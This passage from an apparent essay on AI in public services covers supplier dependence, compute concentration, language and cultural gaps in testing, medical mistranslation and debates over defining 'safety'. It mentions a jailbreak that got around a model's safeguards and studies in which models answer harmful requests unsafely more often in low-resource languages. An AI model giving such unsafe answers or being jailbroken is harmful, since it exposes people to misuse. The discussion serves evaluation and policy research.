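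The effects of a model update are harder to notice than a change in price. Suppose the old version of the model wrongly flags 160 households a month, 40 of which have irregular earnings. The new version also wrongly flags 160, but 90 of them have irregular earnings. Both versions are right about 60% of their flags, so the company has kept to its contract, and the monthly summary looks the same. The city could discover the change by running both versions on the same set of past claims. To do that, it needs advance notice, staff who can compare the results, and a supplier that keeps the old version running until they finish.

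Depending on a supplier also has benefits. The supplier can spread the cost of specialists over many customers, fix a security flaw for all of them at once, and learn from mistakes in other cities. A small city that refused all outside software would probably have worse software and might protect residents' data less well. A city that does use a supplier needs to know what it would do if the supplier changed the terms or disappeared, and whether it could do it before residents' next rent was due.

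### Who has the computing power

Developers train the most capable language models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. A scoring model with 15 inputs, like Amsterdam's Smart Check, does not need such hardware. Control over the chips therefore matters much more for the third column of the table than for the second.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reports that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. Companies from these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and many, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

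The United States hosts three quarters of this computing power, though The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that the country "controls" that share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found the same shares in March 2025, counted machines by location. It points out that a supercomputer's owner may be based in another country, and that customers elsewhere can often use it through cloud services. Private owners held about 85% of the total. Companies therefore have most of the day-to-day control. The governments of the countries where those companies and machines are based can make rules for them, but foreign customers have neither kind of control.

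### The order against Anthropic's models

One example is from June 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

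The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around the safeguards on Fable 5. It considered the jailbreak narrow and minor. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, likewise reported that officials had found ways to bypass safeguards. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted those restrictions on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after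 a two-week government standoff*. Customers had been without it for almost three weeks.

This was a mild test of how badly a public service can suffer. The models had been available for only three days, so hardly any office could have come to rely on them. Anthropic's other models kept working, and competitors sold similar ones. An office that had built a service on Fable 5 could probably have moved it to another model, although it would have had to retest it first.

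It was more revealing as a test of who can stop a system. A single letter cut off customers around the world on the day it arrived, including Americans, although the order was about foreigners. An American city would have lost access along with a Dutch one, but only American voters can hold the officials responsible at an election.

By Lazar's standards, the order had a good purpose, which was to stop criminals from using a powerful model to attack computers, and the US government had clear authority over an American company. The procedure was weaker, because a letter without specifics gives people little to contest. Anthropic made the same complaint. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but that does not make the argument wrong. The order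 also shows how controlling one hazard can create another. An official worried about cyberattacks may have no reason to consider that a housing office abroad will lose its software by the evening.

Anthropic also made changes itself. With Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. When the model returned in July, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Both changes had safety reasons, but they could still have caused problems for a government office. If it had promised claimants to delete their documents within a week, it would have had to break that promise or stop using the model. An office that had tested Fable 5 would have got some of its answers from a different model.

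### The state's own power

Governments, like suppliers, gain power from these systems. In *Republicanism* (2003), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Pettit calls the state a two-edged sword. People need it to protect them from private power, but if unrestrained it can dominate them more thoroughly than any company. The traditional restraints he lists include elections, general laws, a separation of powers, and decisions backed by reasons that people can challenge.

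Cost has also limited checks, though nobody designed it to. Suppose a full check by an investigator costs €150. The city's 400 checks a month cost €60,000, and checking all 20,000 households would cost €3 million, which no council would pay. If software can compare a claim with bank and employer records for 50 cents, the city can check every household every month for €10,000. Most households would go from one check every four years, on average, to one every month, without any change in the law.

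Lazar also argues that when software makes people who break a rule more likely to be punished, it affects their choices much as a harsher punishment would. Suppose the fine for reporting a new job late is €200. If officials detect one late report in 20, a late report costs €10 on average. If software detects 19 in 20, it costs €190. A council that wanted to raise the fine 19-fold would have to hold a public vote, but it can get the same average penalty by buying software.

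Automation can also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves less to officials' discretion, and does not get tired, hungry or proud. This argument has some force. When officials notice only one late report in 20, they can largely choose whose to notice, and may choose a neighbour they dislike. Software that detects nearly all late reports takes that choice away.

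But the people who write the rules and set the thresholds gain the power that caseworkers lose, and they are fewer in number and further from the claimants. Sparks and Jayaram accept this. They claim only that automated rule could reduce domination under the right conditions, including equal influence for citizens over those who run the system and a way to challenge its decisions. Robodebt did not meet that last condition, because it largely dropped the staff checks on mismatches and for several years did not effectively replace them.

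When a council buys cheap checking software, it could also set a limit on how often it may check each household, and lower its fines to allow for the higher chance of being caught. If it notices 19 in 20 late reports, a fine of about €10.50 would still cost late reporters €10 on average. If the council wanted a higher average, it would have to say so and vote on it.

### Public models, open weights and in-house teams

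According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel's second brief, from November 2026, says that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and should choose according to the problem, their resources and their priorities. The panel thinks narrow systems for particular tasks and adapted open models can give countries *sovereign AI*, which roughly means AI they can run and change without depending on a foreign company or government. All three options require investment in data, computing power, skills and institutions. The panel says data has the most value for reuse but currently attracts the least investment.

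An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can download and run it. The main attraction for a public office is stability. A city can test a copy on its own computers for a year knowing that it will not change. Nobody can withdraw that copy, so an order like the one in June would not have switched it off.

But the city then has to do much of what the supplier used to do. It must install security fixes, watch for misuse and decide when to move to a newer model. It still cannot tell from the weights what data the developer used for training. The developer may also stop publishing new models, which would leave the city with one that slowly falls behind. The panel suggests renting computing power to adapt open models cheaply. That works for a country without its own data centres, but if the city also runs the finished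 service on rented machines, the owner of those machines can interrupt it.

A government could go further and pay for a public model, alone or with other countries. It could then decide which languages and training data to include, and publish both. Most countries do not have the spare money and computing power to train a general-purpose model, and they would have to spend both again as better models appeared. A public model would also put training, data and enforcement under one government. Pettit's separation of powers is a reason to give the model to a body that does not run the welfare office, so that officials who want more households flagged cannot change it themselves.

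For a narrow task like scoring claims, an in-house team is the more realistic choice. Five specialists at €90,000 each would cost the city €450,000 a year, more than twice the €210,000 that its supplier could charge. The team could also maintain other systems, or ten cities could share it for €45,000 each. Sharing brings back some of the concentration that Lazar warns about, because one mistake by the team would reach all ten cities, though the cities could see the mistake, correct it and find out who was affected.

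In-house control let Amsterdam test Smart Check, reweight it and finally stop it. It did not help the people who received Robodebt letters, because the government that controlled that narrow system used its control to keep the scheme going. The panel is therefore too hopeful when it says that countries which follow its advice can avoid many of AI's risks. They can avoid some of the risks of depending on others, but a government can still treat people badly with software it owns outright.

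The city can also reduce its dependence without replacing the model. Suppose one claim in ten contains an error. If the model disappeared tomorrow and investigators chose their 400 claims a month at random, they would find about 40 errors a month instead of 240. That would cost the city money, but no household would lose its rent money as a result. To prepare, the city could choose 40 of the 400 claims at random every month while the model is still running. It would find about 20 fewer errors a month, but its investigators would stay in practice at judging claims chosen without the model. The city would also learn how many errors the model misses, and could raise this with the company when the contract came up for renewal.

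## Whose language, categories and institutions the system assumes

Suppose the company behind the city's scoring model sells it unchanged to a city in another country, where most people work informally, many rent without a written agreement, and many cannot read the official language well. The model depends on an *encoded context*, meaning the language, categories and institutions that a system assumes. Its designers may never have written these assumptions down, because they were usually true in the first city.

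### How context enters a system

Context shapes a system as soon as somebody decides what problem it should solve. The first city wanted to find mistakes in claims, so the company built a model that ranks claims. In the second city, the bigger problem might be that half of the eligible households never apply, and the model cannot find those households however accurate it is.

The designers also choose what to record. The first city's form has boxes for an employer, a monthly wage and a tenancy agreement, and the model has learned to rate claims without a payslip as suspicious. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims there contain an error. Payslips are missing from 20 of those 100 and from 18 of the 900 correct claims, so a claim without a payslip contains an error about 53% of the time. In the second city, errors are just as common, but 600 of every 1,000 claims lack a payslip because those households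 trade at a market or work by the day. Only 60 of those 600 claims contain an error. That is 10%, the same rate as among all claims, but the model would still rate all 600 as suspicious.

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues described failures of this kind in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), which draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers. They argued that the usual methods for making models fair rest on Western assumptions, such as that each record belongs to one person. Women in India often borrow a relative's phone, so the data from one phone can describe several people. The usual checks also compare groups that matter in the United States, such as racial groups, and leave out caste, so an office could pass them while making most of its mistakes about people from oppressed castes.

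An AI system takes on the language of its training data as well as the past decisions recorded in them. Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, is a *low-resource* language, meaning that little machine-readable text exists in it. Most studies of machine translation for Tigrinya have used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). Developers often leave the language out of multilingual models. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) adds that a model may mistake Tigrinya for Amharic, because the two languages share a script although their grammar and vocabulary differ.

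A system can also translate each word correctly but miss the meaning of the phrase. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at a February 2026 meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water". If a health chatbot translates her message into English word by word before judging how urgent it is, it may not recognise that she needs care. Sibande was describing a hypothetical failure. A bigger dictionary would prevent it only if it included the phrases women use to talk about birth.

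Tests can share the assumptions of the system they are meant to check. Okolo (2025) points out in *A new writing series* that widely used *benchmarks*, or standard tests of AI models, rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. A translated test still relies on that knowledge because its questions are the same. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN expert group, gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A safeguard tested only on fake bank emails in English might not detect it.

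Finally, designers assume that somebody will catch the remaining mistakes. The first city's suspension rule is harsh, but a tenant there may be able to get free legal advice, complain to an ombudsman or call a local newspaper. If the second city copies the rule but has none of these, a wrong suspension is more likely to go uncorrected.

### A model that passes every test

In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments in Geneva that AI stays safe as it moves between countries when they align how they test it, measure risk and assign responsibility. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) objects that his argument assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

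Orembo separates *model risk*, which comes from what a model can do, from *deployment risk*, which comes from how people use it in a particular place. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses a model risk. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal both pose deployment risks. Government AI safety institutes, which test the most capable ("frontier") models, concentrate on model risk. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still be unsafe once an office starts using it.

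This is almost true by definition, since nobody designs a test of weapons knowledge to show whether people can reach a welfare office. Orembo's claim about institutions is more informative. Many safety measures work only if some other body acts on them. A company's transparency report protects people if a journalist reads it, a regulator can demand changes and a court can enforce them. Orembo lists what such measures depend on: working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet connections, formal jobs that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. In a country without these, the same report may have no effect.

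The welfare scandals in richer countries partly support this. In Australia, a court case and a public inquiry exposed what was wrong with Robodebt, and without them many people might still be paying. But the Netherlands also had working courts, and the highest of them upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Even in rich countries, then, a framework can rely too much on institutions to turn information into remedies.

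The line between the two kinds of risk is also less clear than Orembo suggests. Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, but a tester can discover in a laboratory that a model mistranslates a Tigrinya word. That fault is in the model and the developer can fix it, but it goes unnoticed if nobody tests the language. By contrast, no test of a model could reveal that an office offers no appeal, which only the office can fix.

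The UN panel also says evaluators should examine the deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. In one of its examples, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of patients' sight because an existing care network made sure that those at risk received treatment. In a district without eye doctors, the same software might identify just as many patients but save hardly anyone's sight.

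Model risk is a concern for both rich countries and the Global South, a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia and Oceania. The panel considers the Global South more vulnerable to the misuse of AI because many of its countries have less capacity to respond. Orembo also accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns.

### From antibiotics to insecticides

Orembo's most alarming example, that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", comes from the UN panel's July 2026 report. The panel describes how machine translation into Tigrinya turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had been given intravenous insecticides. The panel's source is *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google Translate.

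Nigatu and colleagues evaluated translations of 500 English sentences into each of two languages, Tigrinya and Amharic. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization documents, and half from discharge summaries a Boston hospital had written for its patients. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their judgements. Google Translate failed to convey the meaning of 46.6% of the sentences addressed to patients and 38.5% of the general health sentences, and it made some mistakes repeatedly.

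| Language | English term | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | Antibiotic | Insecticide |
| Tigrinya | Gonorrhoea | Diabetes |
| Tigrinya | Fever | Coughing |
| Amharic | Blood count | Blood pressure |
| Amharic | Seizure | Erosion |
| Amharic | Incision | Ankle |

Other errors came from words the software left out. It dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", an instruction to keep weight off an injured limb, which reversed the meaning. In one Amharic sentence, it left out the drug name, amoxicillin, but kept the dose.

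To capture a wide range of errors, the researchers deliberately included sentences that changed a lot when Google Translate translated them into the other language and back, so these percentages do not show how often it makes mistakes in everyday use. The researchers did not follow any patients, so the study is evidence of a dangerous fault but not that anyone was harmed. Google may have corrected some of these words since. Neither the panel's short account nor Orembo's mentions how the sentences were chosen, and a reader could easily mistake the example for something that happened in a clinic.

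Even so, the study strongly supports testing in each language. In a small pilot, the same software mistranslated only 6% of the sentences into Arabic, which has far more digital text than Tigrinya. A hospital that tested the software in Arabic and assumed similar results in Tigrinya would have badly underestimated the error rate.

The researchers also tried two ways of reducing errors without changing the translation software. They had a language model rewrite the English more simply, or they translated the English into Arabic and then into the target language. Both methods produced more error-free translations. Going through Arabic reduced the share of high-risk errors in Tigrinya sentences for patients by 6.8 percentage points, and rewriting reduced it by 3.6 points in Amharic. But rewriting sometimes added false details, such as turning "stump" into "remaining part of your hand" when the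 original did not say which limb was involved. With either method, "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide" in Tigrinya.

Earlier research found that doctors can spot some critical errors if the software translates its own output back into English. If it has translated "antibiotic" into the Tigrinya word for "insecticide", the doctor should notice when "insecticide" comes back. But if the software has learned to match the two words in both directions, the wrong word could come back as "antibiotic", and the doctor would see nothing unusual, though someone who reads Tigrinya would notice the mistake at once.

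### How large the safety gap is

Safety includes refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help with a theft, as well as translating accurately. The UN panel states that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages than in English. One of its sources is XSafety, a 2024 study that tested four models in 10 languages. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), XSafety found that all four gave significantly more unsafe answers outside English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August 2026, also reports that studies consistently find weaker safety in such languages.

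A larger study shows that this is no longer true of every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five developers with 315 harmful requests in each of 10 languages, including English, Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. They ran each model with different settings for how much its answers vary, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent every request 10 times to each configuration and collected about 1.9 million answers. The overall share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

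Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. The researchers checked whether models in the family with the strongest reversal were refusing only because they had not understood the question. This explained about 2% of the answers, too few to account for the difference. But 16 of the 22 configurations came from this one family, so the result does not show that developers in general have made their models as safe in other languages as in English. Some other developers' models were still less safe outside English.

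A single failure rate cannot show why a model does worse in another language, so the researchers separated the possible causes with this formula:

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- *θ*, the model's overall tendency to answer safely, and *δ*, how much this changes in the language concerned;
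- *β*, how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- *γ*, the extra difficulty of the language across all requests;
- *τ*, the difficulty that remains for this particular request in this language;
- *α*, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 3 and *β* is 1. In English, where the other terms are zero, the model answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In another language, where *δ* is 0, *γ* is 0.5 and *τ* is 1, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. Without *τ* it would be 82%, so the language in general accounts for 6 points of the fall and the particular request for the other 20. A developer who knew this would work on that type of request instead of the model's handling of the whole language.

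Poor translation of the test questions explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few severe mistranslations made some questions look much harder than they were. Native speakers also identified requests that were difficult despite perfect translation, because they relied on a culturally specific idea.

This fits two other findings. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how models represent harmful requests internally. Within a language, translated and locally adapted versions of a request had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to what the model had learned about safety in English. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested leading open models and found that requests adapted to local circumstances revealed failures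 that translated ones missed.

Test results can also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French. Developers often cite such datasets as evidence that they cover many languages, but the audit found that these claims frequently did not hold for individual languages. For example, a company could report an average of 92% safe answers across 50 languages after scoring 95% in 45 of them and 65% in the other five. Speakers of those five languages could not tell from the average how often the system's answers are safe in their own language.

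The gap in refusing harmful requests has therefore narrowed, or even reversed, for some models, but these models may still serve people poorly in the same languages. A model could refuse every dangerous request in Tigrinya and still tell a patient to take insecticide. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual safety benchmarks measure only whether a model refuses.

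The UN panel cites recent studies that find accuracy gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages, with no sign of narrowing. As an example of what local adaptation can achieve, it also describes a health assistant in one country's national health app that was 93% accurate at assessing patients on first contact, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product.

### Efforts to test in more places

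The panel finds that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so its geography resembles that of computing power. Several organisations are trying to produce evidence elsewhere. On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founder members include Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, argued that groups working close to the people affected can find risks that laboratory tests miss. According to Digital Watch, the network planned five projects for its first year:

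- benchmarks for AI in many languages;
- a classification of harms related to gender, to improve the reporting of incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on the labour market;
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The network is also preparing a *Global South AI Safety Report*. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says it will cover how people build, use and maintain AI systems in these countries, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The first edition is due before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Vukosi Marivate, one of the report's two chairs, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, are both members of the UN panel. Their experience should help both projects, but the overlap means that agreement between the two reports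 would not be entirely independent confirmation.

A day before the network's launch, India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The companies promised to publish anonymised summaries of how people use their systems, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports, and to strengthen testing in different languages and contexts.

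*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment on multilingual testing the first of its kind but notes that it is not binding. The two promises could support each other. If the published summaries showed that many people were asking health questions in Hausa, for example, testers would know where to start. But a company could translate an old English test, publish one average and claim to have kept its word. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* calls it essential to strengthen how the commitments are carried out. At the network's launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe.

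Public bodies that buy AI could supply some of that pressure by asking for results in the languages their residents speak. Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) goes further and asks that organisations in the Global South be able to evaluate systems before governments use them in areas such as welfare, health and policing. It also warns that making different countries' rules compatible could export weaker safeguards. If the second city has to accept a certificate from the first, it may lose the right to ask how the model treats households without payslips.

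### The cost of testing everywhere

Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, objected at the launch that careful testing with local communities is hard to extend to thousands of languages and cultural settings. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub is working on 50 of them.

Testing AI systems in many languages takes a lot of time. If a test of a medical translator has 500 sentences, and two native speakers and a doctor each spend 10 minutes on every sentence, the test takes 250 hours of work. The UN panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations for AI systems to include them. Testing 1,000 languages would take 250,000 hours, or nearly 150 years of full-time work for one person, and the developer might update the model before the testing was finished. For many languages,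 it would also be hard to find a doctor with the time.

This is a strong argument against requiring a developer to test every possible use, but a public office has a much smaller task. Suppose 17,000 of the first city's 20,000 households read the official language well, 2,700 read one of five other languages, and the other 300 speak 40 languages between them. The city could test its systems in six languages and offer the 300 households an interpreter by telephone. It does not need AI for the letter that asks for documents, because the text hardly changes between households and a professional can translate it once into each of the five languages.

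Countries can also share the work. Orembo accepts that Africa's 54 countries cannot each build an advanced testing institute, and proposes a regional one under the African Union. It could maintain tests for languages that cross borders, such as Swahili, and lend specialists to smaller countries. Each country would still have to check its own benefit rules and appeals. Where nobody can test a risky use, an office can keep a person in charge or not use the system. The panel similarly holds that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes uses until someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

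### Local norms and local differences

Adapting a system to local norms can also build local injustice into it. Suppose people in the second city expect the husband to handle the money. A designer who wanted to respect this custom might register every claim in the husband's name and send the payments to his phone. More families might accept the system, but a wife whose husband kept the money would have no claim of her own. Caste hierarchy is also a local norm, and Sambasivan and colleagues want designers to take it into account in order to reduce its effects.

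Designers therefore need to know about a norm even when they do not want to follow it. At the network's launch, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane hub, gave the example of a farming adviser that speaks with a male voice. Where inequality between men and women is high, it could increase violence against the women who use it. A designer who knows this can offer a female voice or text messages, which could make the tool safer for women without endorsing their husbands' jealousy.

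It also matters who speaks for a place. Governments may describe their own preferences as local values, and so may the better-off people whom foreign companies are most likely to consult. Asking women, tenants and minorities separately makes designers more likely to hear about a norm from the people it harms. Some disagreements will remain. For example, a city that pays each adult separately may offend many residents. It can defend the choice by citing women's right to the money, but it cannot claim the choice is culturally neutral.

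The term "Global South" covers very different places, and Okolo treats its regions separately. India launched an AI safety institute in January 2025, and the United Arab Emirates finances its own family of language models. At that time, no country in the non-Latin Caribbean had published a national AI strategy. Countries also differ internally. India has 22 official languages, so a test in Hindi would show little about how well a model serves a farmer who speaks only Tamil. Countries may gain influence by negotiating as a group, but a single evaluation result for the whole Global South would hide the differences between them, just as a single average for 50 languages would hide the differences between languages.

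Grouping countries this way also leaves out people in rich ones. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told the launch meeting that in AI the global north consists of "two countries and a few companies". Okolo notes that AI in health care and social benefits also disproportionately harms disadvantaged groups in wealthy countries. A Tigrinya-speaking family that moved to the first city would have working courts and a free press, but would still receive a letter it could not read.

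## Should injustice count as a safety failure?

Robodebt counts as unsafe even under the oldest engineering definition, but other failures are harder to classify. The neighbouring city's model wrongly flags 15% of the correct claims in group B and 6.7% of those in group A. Suppose an official clears every wrong flag within a week, no payment stops and nobody falls ill. People in group B have still been wrongly suspected more than twice as often, and nobody asked them whether they accepted this. Many people would call that unfair, but the broad and narrow views differ on whether it is also unsafe.

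The dispute over what counts as "safety" has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field influence what its researchers read, who works with whom and which experts governments consult. In the neighbouring city, those boundaries could determine whether a safety officer may spend her budget on investigating why group B gets more wrong flags.

### How "safety" came to cover more

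In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm, such as trauma, prejudice and bullying. Creep is *horizontal* when people apply a concept to a new kind of thing, and *vertical* when they apply it to milder cases of the old kind. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The word later spread horizontally to cover adults at work and messages online, and vertically to cover single or unintended acts.

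Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in AI safety. Their baseline is the safety-science definition, which covers harm to people's health, property and the environment. They chose it because many researchers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards rely on the definition, and specialists broadly agree on what it means. But Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk of What?* that this definition has also widened, since safety engineers began with injury to people and damage to property and only later added damage to the environment. Widening the meaning of safety is therefore not in itself a mistake.

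The term "safety" has expanded to cover both systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice is unfairness that institutions keep reproducing, such as discrimination or damage to democracy. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. If both are new kinds of harm for the term to cover, people who study extinction cannot exclude injustice just because it is new. They could reply that extinction is not really a new kind of harm, because death is the central case of harm to health and extinction is death on the largest possible scale. The newer concern is that humanity could lose control of its future without anybody dying.

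The threshold for psychological harm has fallen. Safety engineers used to count trauma and severe cognitive strain, whereas AI researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. In a benefits office, the old threshold would cover a claimant who has a breakdown after a false accusation, while the new one might also cover a claimant who sleeps badly for two weeks because of a letter.

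Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology. AI systems can adapt to individual users and reach millions of people at once, so they can affect people in ways that a boiler or a signal box cannot. Political motives also contribute, since whoever gets a problem classified as a safety problem may gain money and influence.

They see two benefits. People who manage risks look for more ways a system can hurt someone, and notice how those risks combine. People who write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, have to say which harms they mean and for whom the risk is acceptable. The second benefit depends on somebody insisting that they say this. Otherwise, a vague word makes it easier to avoid being specific.

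On the other hand, researchers quarrel over what belongs in the field and who has authority in it. It also becomes less clear whether safety specialists, ethicists or politicians should handle a problem such as biased scoring. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress. They warn that the word "safety" loses its practical use if everything is a safety issue, but that a strict engineering definition may miss real harm. They ask people to state which definition they are using. Their neutrality is reasonable, because the history of a word does not determine how people should use it now. Deciding that requires an argument, and there are several.

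### Rights and democracy as things at risk

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, object that the usual technical research cannot by itself limit the dangers of advanced AI. Nelson had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before. Their case for a wider definition comes down to this:

1. To make a system safe is to limit the risks it poses to things that matter.
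2. Human rights, social justice and democracy matter.
3. Unless somebody restrains them, people use advanced digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of all three.
4. So making advanced AI safe includes limiting the risks to rights, justice and democracy.

The third premise has good support, including evidence from governments that sought savings rather than profit. The first premise is the weak one. If safety covered everything of value that a system could damage, an ugly office building would be unsafe. Aviation safety protects passengers' lives but not their dignity in the security queue, and nobody thinks the engineers are wrong to leave that out.

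The argument works better if the first premise covers only serious harm to people. It would then include the Dutch tax office's false accusations against thousands of parents, even the parents who never fell ill, but probably not wrong flags that an official clears within a week.

John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the first international AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti made the point by comparison with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination and look after workers who had been laid off.

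The comparison is good, but it supports less than Albergotti wants. American workers can rely on a narrow safety agency partly because another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces the law against discrimination. Where no second agency understands AI, narrowing the first one's job leaves nobody to do the rest. Safety and discrimination are also easier to separate in a factory than in a benefits office. A missing guard on a saw has little to do with unequal pay, but one rule about stopping payments can both discriminate against a group and leave its members unable to pay their rent.

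A wide definition of safety can overload reviewers. Suppose a city's safety officer has ten days to review a new system. If she gives half a day to each of 20 kinds of harm, she will finish on time but understand none of them properly. She would do better to spend two days sorting the list and four days on each of the two most serious harms. A wide definition is manageable if she can use it to decide which harms to examine first and can drop those that turn out not to matter.

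*Risk of What?*, a draft by ten researchers at the University of York, responds to the worry about overload with a practical test, which is whether safety engineers can identify, analyse and evaluate each risk. On that basis, Fearnley and colleagues would widen safety to include psychological harm but not systemic harm. Systemic harms are often slow and indirect, and depend on politics and economics as well as technology, so engineers cannot assess them with the usual methods. Psychological harm is easier to assess because mental health professionals already know how to measure much of it. The researchers also cite a precedent, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological".

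They illustrate the idea with a *bow-tie diagram*, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Measures on either side of the event block the causes or limit the consequences. For the first city, the event could be that an eligible household's rent money stops. An unreadable letter would be a cause, and an interpreter could keep it from leading to the event. Severe distress would be a consequence, which an emergency payment could limit.

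Whether safety engineers can assess a harm is a sensible test, but it does not put the boundary where they do. They class algorithmic discrimination as a systemic harm, yet Amsterdam measured unequal flags in four ways before its model had affected any applicant. They also define psychological harm broadly enough to include frustration and sadness, which an office would find much harder to measure. By this test, unequal errors in a benefits office should count as a safety failure, while a gradual loss of trust in government might not.

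### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not start from what the word has meant. They ask which meaning would serve its purposes best, a method that philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. Their argument has four steps:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what makes existing safety research one field, and should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. What the existing research has in common is that it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
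3. Researchers who choose projects and advisers by how much harm they could prevent will prevent more of it than researchers who first rule out some harms or methods.
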